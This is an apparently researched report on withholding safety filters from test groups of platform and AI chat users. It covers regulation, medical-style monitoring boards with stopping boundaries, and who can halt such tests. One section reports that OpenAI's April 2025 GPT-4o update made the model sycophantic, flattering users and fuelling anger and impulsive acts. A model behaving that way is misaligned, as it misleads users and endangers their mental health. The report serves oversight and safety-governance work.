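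A holdout on the scale of TikTok's would be hard to reconcile with these duties unless the platform had assessed it first. If a platform's risk assessment lists repetitive feeds about self-harm as a danger and names a safeguard as the remedy, withholding that safeguard from a tenth of users leaves those users exposed to that danger. But a small test might not have a critical impact, and the DSA mentions testing algorithms as one way to reduce risk. It doesn't require platforms to ask the people in such tests for consent. A chat service falls under the DSA's strictest rules only if the Commission designates it, or a part of it such as web search.

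### Bills on experiments

Members of Congress have tried since 2019 to regulate online experiments directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The DETOUR Act* (2019) describes the first bill, which would have banned behavioural or psychological experiments on users of very large services without informed consent. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) defined such research to include studying what people visibly do, which would cover almost any product test.

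The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) kept the consent requirement but narrowed it to experiments designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". This would probably have covered Facebook's contagion study. TikTok could have argued that its holdout was exempt because the company was measuring how much people used the app, not trying to change their mood. A company that removes an output filter to see whether it is still needed could also argue that it isn't trying to change users' emotions.

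The 2023 bill set strict rules for the experiments it covered. It applied to services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. Each user had to agree to the specific practice, and accepting general terms didn't count as consent. Nobody under 17 could give valid consent, which would have made covered experiments on minors practically impossible. Companies had to tell affected users about the research at least every 90 days and let them withdraw later. A company that discovered it lacked consent had two business days to get it or delete the data, and had to stop the research if it could do neither.

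The bill would also have required each company to set up an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject covered research. The company would have chosen the board, which is an obvious weakness. To counter this, the FTC would have received details of board members' pay and conflicts of interest, and would have written rules to protect members from the company's influence. AGORA's *DETOUR Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the 2023 bill as defunct.

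The bill with more support is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which a Senate committee approved in August 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to prevent certain harms to minors, including suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and compulsive use. Senator Marsha Blackburn told Carville that this duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. The duty would probably bar a company from withholding an effective safeguard from teenagers to protect engagement. A company with real doubts about a safeguard might still satisfy the duty with a small, carefully monitored test. KOSA would not protect adults.

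KOSA's less noticed limits on market and product research may matter more. The Lobby News' *S. 1748*, a summary of the bill, describes a ban on such research on children under 13 and a requirement of parental consent for those under 17. If withholding a safeguard from a holdout group counts as product research, a company could not include teenagers it knew were under 17 without their parents' consent. The committee approved a substitute text, which may differ on this point.

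The version introduced in the U.S. Congress would also make large platforms publish yearly reports, based on an independent audit, that evaluate how well their safeguards for minors work. The bill allows reliable evidence other than a holdout, though a company might still cite the reporting requirement as a reason to run one. The company would have to give the auditor everything relevant, including the results of any earlier holdout.

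The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, in June 2026 without the duty of care. It would still require platforms to give known minors certain safeguards, such as control over personalised recommendations, so a company could not withhold those for a test. The package also includes the SPY Kids Act, which in its 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *SPY Kids Act*, 2025) bars platforms from market or product research on users they know are children. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), this part applies if a company has actual knowledge of a user's age or wilfully disregards it. To find wilful disregard, a court would probably look for deliberate steps to avoid learning users' ages. TikTok's reported avoidance of age surveys might count as such a step.

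Neither bill's main platform rules fit chat services well. The House definition covers platforms for sharing user-generated content, where people can find and follow one another. The KIDS Act has separate rules for chatbots, and the text that went to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) leaves stronger state chatbot laws in force. The Senate committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) describes as a bill on parental controls and privacy for minors.

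KOSA then stalled on 30 September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to passing it without a full vote. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 attorneys general urged Congress on 3 November to pass the Senate version. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a text.

States may act sooner. Florida's attorney general has proposed a Safe Screens Act that would ban chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. Biometric Update's *Florida proposes Safe Screens Act to put age assurance on social media* reports that the Act would impose fines of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. A company that deliberately switched off the relevant safeguard would struggle to argue that a resulting violation was accidental.

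### Rules by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Common Rule | Federally conducted, funded or regulated research, and institutions that accept the rule | Ethics review, and consent unless the committee waives it |
| Maryland | Human subject research law | Anyone doing research on people, though its reach over product tests is untested | Compliance with the federal research rules |
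| United States and individual states | Bans on unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies | Truthful safety claims, and no substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits don't outweigh |
| Individual states | Negligence and product liability | Companies whose conduct or products injure people | Reasonable care, safe design and adequate warnings, subject to defences such as Section 230 |
| California | SB 243 and SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | A suicide and self-harm protocol, and under SB 1119 a risk assessment before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
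| New York | AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | A protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts |
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Companies testing listed high-risk systems before release | An approved plan, a time limit, informed consent, oversight and reversible decisions |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Designated very large platforms and search engines | Risk assessment every year and before critical changes, and reasonable measures to reduce risk |
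| United States (defunct bill) | DETOUR Act, 2023 version | Services with over 100 million users | Consent and board approval for experiments designed to alter emotions |
| United States (pending bill) | KOSA, Senate version | Social media, games, messaging and video services that minors use | Reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors |
| United States (pending bill) | KIDS Act, House version | Social media platforms, with separate rules for chatbots and games | Specified safeguards for known minors, and limits on product research on children |

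## Setting up an independent monitoring board and its stopping rules

Few of the laws that could apply to an unprotected holdout require anyone outside the company to watch the results while the test is running. In medicine, monitoring boards have done this since the 1960s. According to the FDA's 2006 guidance for trial sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health first recommended formal boards in 1967. The advisers thought someone had to check the results as they came in to keep patients safe, and that the people who designed and ran a trial might not be objective about them.

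### Why outsiders see the results first

A company that hopes to drop an expensive filter has a reason to dismiss a bad week as chance. Seeing interim results can also change how honest staff run the test. Suppose a product team learns after two weeks that the holdout group has had five serious events. The team might tighten its definition of a serious event, follow up complaints less carefully, or add a different filter for that group. It might have a good reason for each change, but nobody could later tell how much the five events had influenced the decision.

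The FDA describes the same problem in drug trials. A sponsor that has seen interim results can't change the trial's outcomes, or stop recruiting one kind of patient, without introducing a bias that nobody can measure or correct. Even the facial expression of someone who has seen the results may give them away. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can adjust the trial for outside reasons, such as a new finding from another company, without raising suspicion.

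The FDA allows exceptions when severe harm is likely and someone has to watch continuously. A company's emergency staff, for example, need to see individual cases to help the users involved. They don't need the totals for each group, and they shouldn't be the people running the test.

### The SMART trial

The closest medical parallel to removing a safeguard that may have become unnecessary is SMART, a trial of interrupting HIV treatment. HIV destroys CD4+ cells, which the immune system needs, and antiretroviral drugs hold the virus back. Doctors had good reasons to wonder whether patients with plenty of CD4+ cells had to take the drugs all the time. *CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment* (SMART Study Group, 2006) gives as reasons the drugs' side effects, the difficulty of keeping to the treatment, and the virus's growing resistance to it. According to i-Base's *Summary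 of STI studies*, UK and US guidelines already let doctors consider interruptions for some patients.

Researchers at 318 centres in 33 countries enrolled 5,472 patients with more than 350 CD4+ cells per cubic millimetre of blood. They randomly assigned 2,752 to continuous treatment. The other 2,720 stopped the drugs, restarted if their count fell below 250, and stopped again once it rose above 350. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group. The main outcome was either an opportunistic disease, which takes hold when the immune system is weak, or death from any cause.

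The researchers had planned for the trial to last nine years. On 11 January 2006, after about two years of follow-up, they stopped enrolment and advised the interruption group to restart treatment. The trial's monitoring board had recommended both steps because, as *Plasma HIV Viral Rebound following Protocol-Indicated Cessation of ART* reports, the interim results clearly favoured continuous treatment.

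In the interruption group, 120 patients had died or developed an opportunistic disease, compared with 47 in the continuous group. The rates were 3.3 and 1.3 per 100 person-years, and the hazard ratio was 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.7). For death alone, the hazard ratio was 1.8. When the researchers adjusted for each patient's latest CD4+ count and virus level, the hazard ratio for death or opportunistic disease fell from 2.6 to 1.5, which suggests that lower counts and more virus explained much of the harm.

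The kinds of harm were unexpected. Interruption was supposed to spare patients the drugs' side effects, but the hazard ratio for major heart, kidney and liver disease was 1.7. Doctors usually associated these complications with the treatment, according to aidsmap's conference report, *CROI*. NEJM Clinician reports that 55 patients in the interruption group died and doctors attributed only 4 of those deaths to opportunistic disease. The most common known causes were cancers unrelated to HIV (11) and cardiovascular events (7).

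A doctor treating one heart attack in the interruption group would have had little reason to blame the missing drugs. Only someone comparing the two groups could see the pattern. A board for an unprotected holdout therefore needs reports of every serious event in both groups, including kinds nobody expects the safeguard to affect. The FDA gives boards similar advice, because sponsors can't anticipate every kind of harm.

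At the observed rates, if the trial had not stopped early, another year of interrupted treatment for 2,720 patients would have led to about 54 more deaths or opportunistic illnesses. According to *Risk for Opportunistic Disease and Death after Reinitiating Continuous Antiretroviral Therapy*, the excess risk fell after patients resumed continuous treatment but did not disappear. The researchers could measure this because they followed everyone until July 2007, as *Inflammation, Coagulation and Cardiovascular Disease in HIV-Infected Individuals* reports. A board for a holdout should likewise keep reviewing events for some time after the safeguard is back.

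SMART was easier to justify than most holdouts would be, because its patients had volunteered and might have benefited from taking fewer drugs. It still found that interrupting treatment, which competent doctors had considered reasonable, caused serious harm.

### When a test needs a board

The FDA's 2006 guidance recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, whatever its size. Other reasons to have one are that the participants are fragile, that serious harm is already suspected, or that an interim result could make it unethical to continue. Most early trials and short trials of symptom relief do not need one.

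The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) "strongly recommends" a board when participants are at risk of serious illness or death. As of July 2026, the FDA still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 guidance it would replace remained current. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, leaves more to the sponsor. Under its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board. The FDA issued E6(R3) as final guidance in September 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026).

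FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research in which researchers enrol patients without consent. The same reasoning applies well to holdouts. People who have agreed to a test can at least watch for trouble and leave, but people who don't know they are in one depend entirely on someone else to notice.

A test that only removes a swear-word filter for some users doesn't need a monitoring board. A sponsor should have one if its worst plausible estimate of the test's harm includes even one extra serious injury, or if it hasn't asked users for consent and the harm could be more than trivial.

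### Members and conflicts of interest

A board can have as few as three members. Most include doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one statistician who knows how to analyse accumulating results. The FDA suggests adding an ethicist when the risks are unusually high, and sometimes a person with the disease or a close relative, who is not in the trial. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA advises sponsors to consider whether the board needs an expert in informatics and technology.

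For a test of a self-harm filter, five people would probably be enough:

- a psychiatrist who treats people in crisis
- a statistician who has served on a monitoring board before
- an engineer who understands how the service assigns users to groups and records conversations
- an ethicist
- someone who has been through a suicidal crisis and no longer uses the service

If the missing safeguard could also endanger bystanders, the board needs someone who knows that danger, such as a fraud investigator.

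Board members should have no financial interest in the result and no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee. The 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views on the treatments. The experts whose disagreement justified the holdout should therefore explain their positions to the board rather than sit on it.

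No board is completely independent, because the sponsor usually chooses and pays its members. The FDA admits this, and warns that a very strict definition of independence would exclude the people who know most. AI companies will find it especially difficult to recruit independent experts, since many people who understand these models have worked for or own shares in one of a few large developers. A reasonable compromise is to require that the chair and the statistician have no such ties, let the ethics committee reject any proposed member, and publish every member's interests.

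### Sessions and the charter

A board meeting usually begins with an open session, which the sponsor can attend. Members discuss things such as recruitment, missing data and how many people have dropped out, using figures that combine all the groups. The sponsor then leaves, and in the closed session an independent statistician presents the results for each group. The board keeps separate minutes of this session and normally keeps them confidential until the trial ends.

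Afterwards the board gives the sponsor its recommendation, with no more data than the sponsor needs to decide. It usually recommends continuing, but it can also recommend a pause, a halt or a smaller change, such as excluding patients who turn out to be at higher risk. In a holdout, a smaller change could be restoring the filter for users who talk to the model late at night, if most of the harm occurs among them.

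Some sponsors label the groups A and B so that the board will judge them neutrally. The FDA recommends telling the board which group is which, because the right response to a difference depends on which group did worse. Six extra injuries among people without a filter would be a reason to restore it for 100,000 users. If those injuries were instead among people with the filter, the filter might be harmful, but the board would want much stronger evidence before the company removed it for 10 million.

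A written charter sets out the board's rules. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, it covers how the sponsor selects members and checks for conflicts of interest, how often they meet, how many must attend, which analyses they receive, who else may see the results, and what they can recommend. The board and sponsor should agree on the charter before the first participant enrols. The draft also bars the board from redesigning the trial after seeing results for each group, for the same reason that the sponsor shouldn't see them.

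### Checking the results more than once

A board that checks often enough will eventually see an alarming difference that is due only to chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a board uses that standard at four evenly spaced checks and stops the test at the first significant result, it has about a 13% chance of a false alarm.

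Stopping boundaries solve this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. The table shows two common boundaries, named after the statisticians who proposed them. For each, it gives the *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the groups do not really differ) that would stop a trial with four checks.

| Check | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
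| Second | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Fourth | about 0.05 | 0.043 |

The Haybittle–Peto rule is easy to explain and hardly affects the final analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it almost impossible to stop at the first check, when estimates are unreliable, and gets steadily less strict after that. Both keep the overall chance of a false positive at about 5%.

The O'Brien–Fleming figures assume a fixed number of evenly spaced checks, which is awkward if the board has to call an emergency meeting. Alpha-spending removes that restriction. The sponsor treats the 5% as a budget and decides in advance how much of it the board may have spent by each stage of data collection. A cautious plan modelled on O'Brien–Fleming spends only about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points by the halfway stage, while an even plan spends 2.5. At each meeting, the statistician calculates the boundary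 from what remains in the budget. The board can meet at any time, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the trend in the data, which would invalidate the calculation.

Trial planners usually set these boundaries to decide when a treatment's benefit is clear enough to stop early. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm. Wrongly stopping for harm mainly means losing the trial, whereas doctors may prescribe a drug to millions of people if a board wrongly declares it effective. But when a drug also seems to be saving lives, for example, the board may need to measure a side effect precisely before deciding whether patients are better off.

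In a holdout, a false alarm does even less harm, because the users get back the filter that everyone else has. But a redundant filter will go on blocking harmless requests, and the people in the test will have taken a risk without settling whether the filter is needed.

Early results that look safe are also not a good reason to end a holdout. In the four-week example, the chance of a first week without a serious event is 37% if the filter is redundant, and still 5% if the filter prevents two out of three events.

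### Weekly boundaries for a holdout

The four-week test of 100,000 users described earlier should produce about 1 serious event a week if the filter is redundant and 3 a week in the worst case. The board could check the running total at the end of each week and stop the test if the total has reached 4 events by week one, 6 by week two, 8 by week three or 9 by week four.

The Poisson formula gives the chances for week one. With 1 event expected, the chance of 4 or more is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 1.9%. With 3 expected, it is 1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5), or 35%. The chances for later weeks are harder to calculate, because a test can stop in a given week only if it has not already stopped.

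| End of week | Stop at | Chance of reaching that total if the filter is redundant | Stopped by then, redundant | Stopped by then, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 59% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 4.4% | 87% |

The third column adds up to 6.9%, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most about 7%. The true figure is lower, at 4.4%, because the sum counts a test twice if it would cross two boundaries, though it can only stop once.

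In the worst case, weekly checks against these boundaries would reduce the average number of extra people injured from 8 to about 4.6, because the test would run for an average of 2.3 weeks instead of always running for four.

These boundaries are much looser than the ones for benefit. Under Haybittle–Peto's threshold of 0.001, the board would have to wait for 6 events in week one, 9 by week two and 11 by week three. It would stop a harmful test in the first week only 8% of the time instead of 35%. Requiring 11 events by week three would also be absurd, since 9 are enough to raise the alarm in week four and the total can't go down.

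The same logic may justify stopping below the boundary, which boards call stopping for futility. With the earlier non-inferiority margin of 2 extra events a week, the test can't show that the filter is safe to remove once a sixth event occurs. If that was the test's only purpose, the board should recommend ending it, even in week three or four.

A board also has to allow for the number of harms it tracks. If it applied these boundaries separately to ten unrelated kinds of injury, each with the same expected rate, it would have about a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to set the boundaries for all serious events combined and have members read the cases for patterns.

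### Checking continuously

Other methods let a board check after every event without increasing false alarms. One of the oldest, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two explanations fit the data. If *n* events have occurred after *t* weeks, a rate of 3 a week makes that outcome 3^*n* × e^(−2*t*) times as likely as a rate of 1 a week. The board stops the test when this ratio reaches 20. If the filter is redundant, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the board checks.

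Under this rule, the test would stop if the third event came within about a day of the start, the fourth within five days or the sixth within twelve and a half days. A cluster of injuries on the first Monday would end the test that day instead of at the weekend. In return, the totals needed to stop the test at the end of each week would be slightly higher, starting with 5 in week one. In the worst case, the rule would stop 23% of tests in the first week and 81% within four weeks, compared with 35% and 87% for the weekly boundaries.

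Weekly boundaries are better if the board can act only once a week. If software counts the events and can restore the filter immediately, continuous checking is more attractive, or the sponsor can lower the threshold from 20 and accept more false alarms.

### Adapting the board to an AI service

Finding out about harm is the hardest part of the board's job. Clinics in SMART examined the patients regularly, but a chat service may never hear from an injured user again.

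The company controls its own logs, so a board that receives only company summaries can't check those summaries against the logs. The board's statistician should be able to read the raw event records and the list of who is in each group. The company should also hide each group's results from its own staff, since testing software often shows them to anyone who opens the page. Before the test, the statistician can send invented events through the system to see whether they all arrive. A trial week in which both groups keep the filter would show whether the recording itself creates a difference between them.

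**Judging events.** Under both FDA and ICH guidance, a separate committee should decide whether a user's message about a hospital visit counts as a serious event, without knowing which group the user was in. The board shouldn't decide this, because it has seen the results. Staff at a chat service would have to remove the filter's messages from each transcript so that the committee couldn't immediately guess the group. The company must also search equally hard for events in both groups. If the filter sends a report whenever it blocks something, the group with the filter will generate more reports and may appear to have more harm.

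The weekly boundaries assume that the board hears about every event by the end of the week in which it happens. If the board has heard about only half of them by its first meeting, it should expect to see 1.5 events in the worst case, and its chance of stopping the test that week drops from 35% to 7%. If every report arrives exactly one week late, the expected number of extra injuries rises from 4.6 to 6.1. The board should count events by the date they happened and estimate how many have not yet been reported. When delays are long, the sponsor could expose people for one week and then wait for the reports before continuing.

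Some harms may not appear in the company's logs. A user who dies or goes to hospital may just stop using the service, and bystanders never had an account. The company can send short surveys to both test groups, ask volunteers for an emergency contact, and give families and the public an easy way to report harm. With consent, it can check death or hospital records. When it learns that a user has died or been injured, it should also check which test group they were in. The board can compare how many accounts become inactive in each group, although people also leave a service for many harmless reasons.

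AI companies may change a model several times a month, and an update can make the earlier results irrelevant. The sponsor should keep the same model for both groups throughout a four-week test if it can. If it has to fix a security problem, it should update the model for both groups at the same time and tell the board beforehand.

The board then needs two counts, one from the start of the test and one from the update. Suppose there have been 5 events by the end of week two, just below the boundary. If the board restarts the count at zero, 3 more events in the following week would not stop the test, even though the total of 8 would have stopped it under the original rule. Someone who suspected that the test was going badly could use an update to keep it running.

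### Whether boards are too slow for software

The strongest practical objection to a monitoring board is that it is too slow. Some boards in medicine meet only once a year, while a company can switch a filter back on for 100,000 people in minutes. The FDA accepts in its 2024 draft that a board may be impractical and of little value for a trial that enrols and finishes quickly.

Such a trial still needs independent oversight. If a short trial's safety depends on it, the FDA suggests planned pauses so the board can review the results before the sponsor continues, or a single independent monitor who can act faster than a committee. A holdout could begin with 5,000 users for a week, pause, and then expand. A group that small would probably have no serious events, but the board would find any mistakes during the pause, such as minors in the test or a rescue rule that doesn't work.

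During the main part of the test, software can restore the filter for the whole holdout group as soon as the count crosses a boundary or a single event on a list of the worst outcomes occurs. The board then meets within a day or two to decide whether the alarm was real, and the filter stays on until it decides.

A pause is less disruptive than ending the test, so its threshold can be lower. If the software pauses the test at 3 serious events in week one instead of 4, it will pause 8% of the time when the filter is redundant and 58% of the time in the worst case. The board can then read the three cases and may decide to continue if, for example, one was a car accident unrelated to the service.

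Automatic halts work best with events that the company can detect immediately. At the rates used earlier, the sponsor should expect about 10 dangerous replies in the holdout group after three days if the filter is redundant and about 30 if it is not. A halt at 20 would stop the test about 0.3% of the time in the first case and about 98% of the time in the second. If the sponsor expects more dangerous replies and wants to know whether they cause injuries, it has to set the threshold well above the number it predicted, or the replies it expected will probably stop the test.

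Serious injuries are different because most of the delay is in learning about them. Software that can restore a filter in a minute does not help if news of a hospital admission takes three weeks to arrive. The software also counts only what its designers chose to measure, and SMART's designers did not expect interrupting treatment to cause more heart disease. A board is slower, but it can notice that two injured users had the same unusual kind of conversation, or ask why one country has reported nothing at all.

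An automatic halt also depends on settings that someone in the company can change. The charter should record the thresholds before the test starts, and the software should notify the board whenever anyone changes them. The software should also restore the filter automatically if the event data stop arriving, because otherwise a broken log would look the same as a week without injuries.

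## Deciding who can halt the test and what is owed afterwards

In medicine, most monitoring boards only advise the sponsor, so a board may conclude that a trial is hurting people and still be unable to end it. Other people involved in the trial can stop it, but a company that withholds a safeguard from its own users may have no one in those roles. It therefore has to decide before the test who can turn the safeguard back on.

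### Stopping powers in medicine

Participants can leave a medical trial whenever they like. Leaving protects only the person who leaves, and people who don't know they are in a test can't choose to leave.

Investigators, the doctors who run a trial at each hospital, can take a patient off a treatment or stop enrolling new patients. They know their own patients well but usually don't know how the two groups compare across the whole trial. An investigator who stops enrolling may also lose research funding and a publication.

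The monitoring board does know how the groups compare, but the sponsor can normally accept or reject its recommendation.

An ethics committee can stop a study even if the sponsor objects. Under the Common Rule, it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or participants come to unexpected serious harm. The committee doesn't normally see the results for each group, so it depends on somebody else to warn it. The harm in a holdout may also not count as "unexpected", because the sponsor knows that people without the safeguard will come to harm if the safeguard works. The committee can solve both problems by approving the study only on condition that the sponsor follows the monitoring board's advice to halt and sends the committee a copy. A sponsor that ignored the advice would then lose its approval.

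Regulators can also halt some tests. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold, and the sponsor can't resume until the agency agrees. European authorities can suspend or end a test under Article 60 of the AI Act, though that article covers few tests of chatbots. No US agency appears to have a comparable power over ordinary product tests, so a state attorney general would usually have to ask a court to order a halt.

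### Advisory and binding boards

One reason for a board to only advise is that the sponsor has to answer for the test in court. The sponsor may also know things that the board doesn't, such as a fault in the logs or a result from another study. Board members work part-time and can be wrong, and they might hesitate to raise a mild concern if every recommendation were an order.

The argument for making a board's decisions binding is that the sponsor's conflict of interest, which makes the board necessary, also gives the sponsor a reason to reject its advice.

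Advisory boards work in medicine largely because a sponsor that rejects their advice has to deal with people who have stronger powers. The FDA expects sponsors to report a board's safety recommendations to the agency and to the ethics committees. Investigators can refuse to continue, and board members can resign. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial run mainly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board thought the company might have used outdated data and alerted a US government research institute, which made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published a figure of 76%. The dispute was about reporting a result, not stopping a trial, but the board succeeded because it could take its concern outside the company.

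A company testing its own chat service may face no regulator, ethics committee or outside doctors. If board members resign under a confidentiality agreement, the public may never learn why.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers could stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities, describes four arrangements, each harder to refuse than the last. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or be legally required to pause. The paper warns that antitrust law may get in the way. A contract between one company and its own monitoring board avoids that problem because it involves no competitors. But public pressure can work on a company only if people find out what the board advised.

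A sensible compromise is to make the board's advice binding only when it recommends halting the test, since halting a holdout unnecessarily does little harm. The sponsor can keep the final say on everything else, such as changing a survey.

### Who could stop a test inside a company

Companies divide these powers differently, but the following is probably typical.

| Role | What they can see | What they can switch off | What they stand to lose |
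|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Technical alerts, but few reports of injuries | The test, within minutes | Goodwill, if the alarm is false |
| Experiment owner | Usually the results for each group | The test | Months of work, and perhaps a promotion |
| Safety team | Complaints and flagged conversations, but not always each user's group | Often nothing without the owner's agreement | Influence over later decisions |
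| Executive | Summaries | Any test | Revenue or a launch date |
| Board committee | Reports from management, often weeks later | Any test, by instructing executives | Good relations with management |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company has agreed to show | Nothing | Access and future work |

The engineer can act fastest but is unlikely to know that anyone has been hurt. The experiment owner often knows the most and has the most to lose by stopping. Hiding the results from the owner, as a monitoring board requires, reduces the temptation to continue, but it also keeps the owner from noticing the harm.

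Safety staff are in the weakest position if they can object to a test but not stop it. TikTok's product manager for digital well-being reportedly objected to the placebo tests before they began, and the company ran them anyway.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite doubts among the people who had tested the new version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

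OpenAI had weakened a protection by accident and gave the update to everyone, so this was not an unprotected holdout. Developers train a model partly by rewarding the replies they prefer, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

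Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and the users seemed to like it. Such tests measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, so the test was likely to favour the fault that OpenAI needed to find. The standard laboratory evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

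Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and these subjective doubts, and it launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty change could have caused new faults. Some people may therefore have used the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

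OpenAI then changed its process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and A/B tests look good. It added checks for sycophancy, planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. These are improvements, but OpenAI didn't name anyone who could block a launch alone. A tester with a vague but correct worry might still have to persuade the people who want to launch.

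The slow rollback also matters for a holdout. Turning a filter back on is probably much easier than replacing a model, but a sponsor should rehearse it with a few staff accounts and time it.

### The powers of current oversight bodies

AI companies have recently announced several oversight bodies, but these mostly deal with model releases and general safety practices, not with live tests on users.

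OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors that oversees the company's safety practices. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can require the company to make changes or halt a release. It could presumably tell management to stop a live test it knew about. But OpenAI described running its A/B tests before deciding whether to launch, so a committee that reviews launches might not hear of a test until it had ended.

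Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models become more capable and dangerous, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The 2024 version, since revised, gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant training and deployment decisions and handling reports that the company had broken the policy. The officer could refuse approval rather than only advise, but the policy is about catastrophic risks, so a test of an ordinary self-harm filter would probably fall outside it.

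In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) so they can check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

The first such team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive access and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can question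 those redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators with less access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR still has no access to customer data. Its staff might learn that a holdout exists and read the plan, but they probably couldn't read the conversations or find out whether anyone had been hurt.

METR has no stated power to halt anything. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the arrangement lets others verify what Anthropic does, which is different from stopping it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. On this view, Amodei's comparison with the officials who supervise banks from inside is misleading, because those officials are backed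 by a government.

Gyges is right about authority, but he wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms and probably underrates the power to publish. The public learned of TikTok's holdout only because a journalist obtained a sealed document. An evaluator with the right to describe such a test could have disclosed it years earlier, although even a prompt report usually comes after people have been exposed.

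Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the accord's text. TikTok is not a signatory. Each signatory agrees to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls are "operating as intended", and to have an independent committee of its board receive the auditors' reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

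The auditor can only report, while the committee's duty to see that problems are fixed implies that it can order a halt. But a committee that waits for reports is unlikely to act within hours. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company could therefore comply fully and still have nobody outside management able to stop a holdout on the day it went wrong.

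### A model allocation of stopping power

A sponsor can fill this gap by making the test easy to stop and hard to restart:

1. Software restores the safeguard as soon as the count of serious events reaches a stopping boundary.
2. Any one of several named people can also restore it at once, without permission or proof. They should include the engineer on call, the experiment owner, the head of safety, a senior executive, every member of the monitoring board and the chair of the ethics committee.
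3. Whoever halts the test writes down the reason within a day, and the company promises not to punish a halt made in good faith.
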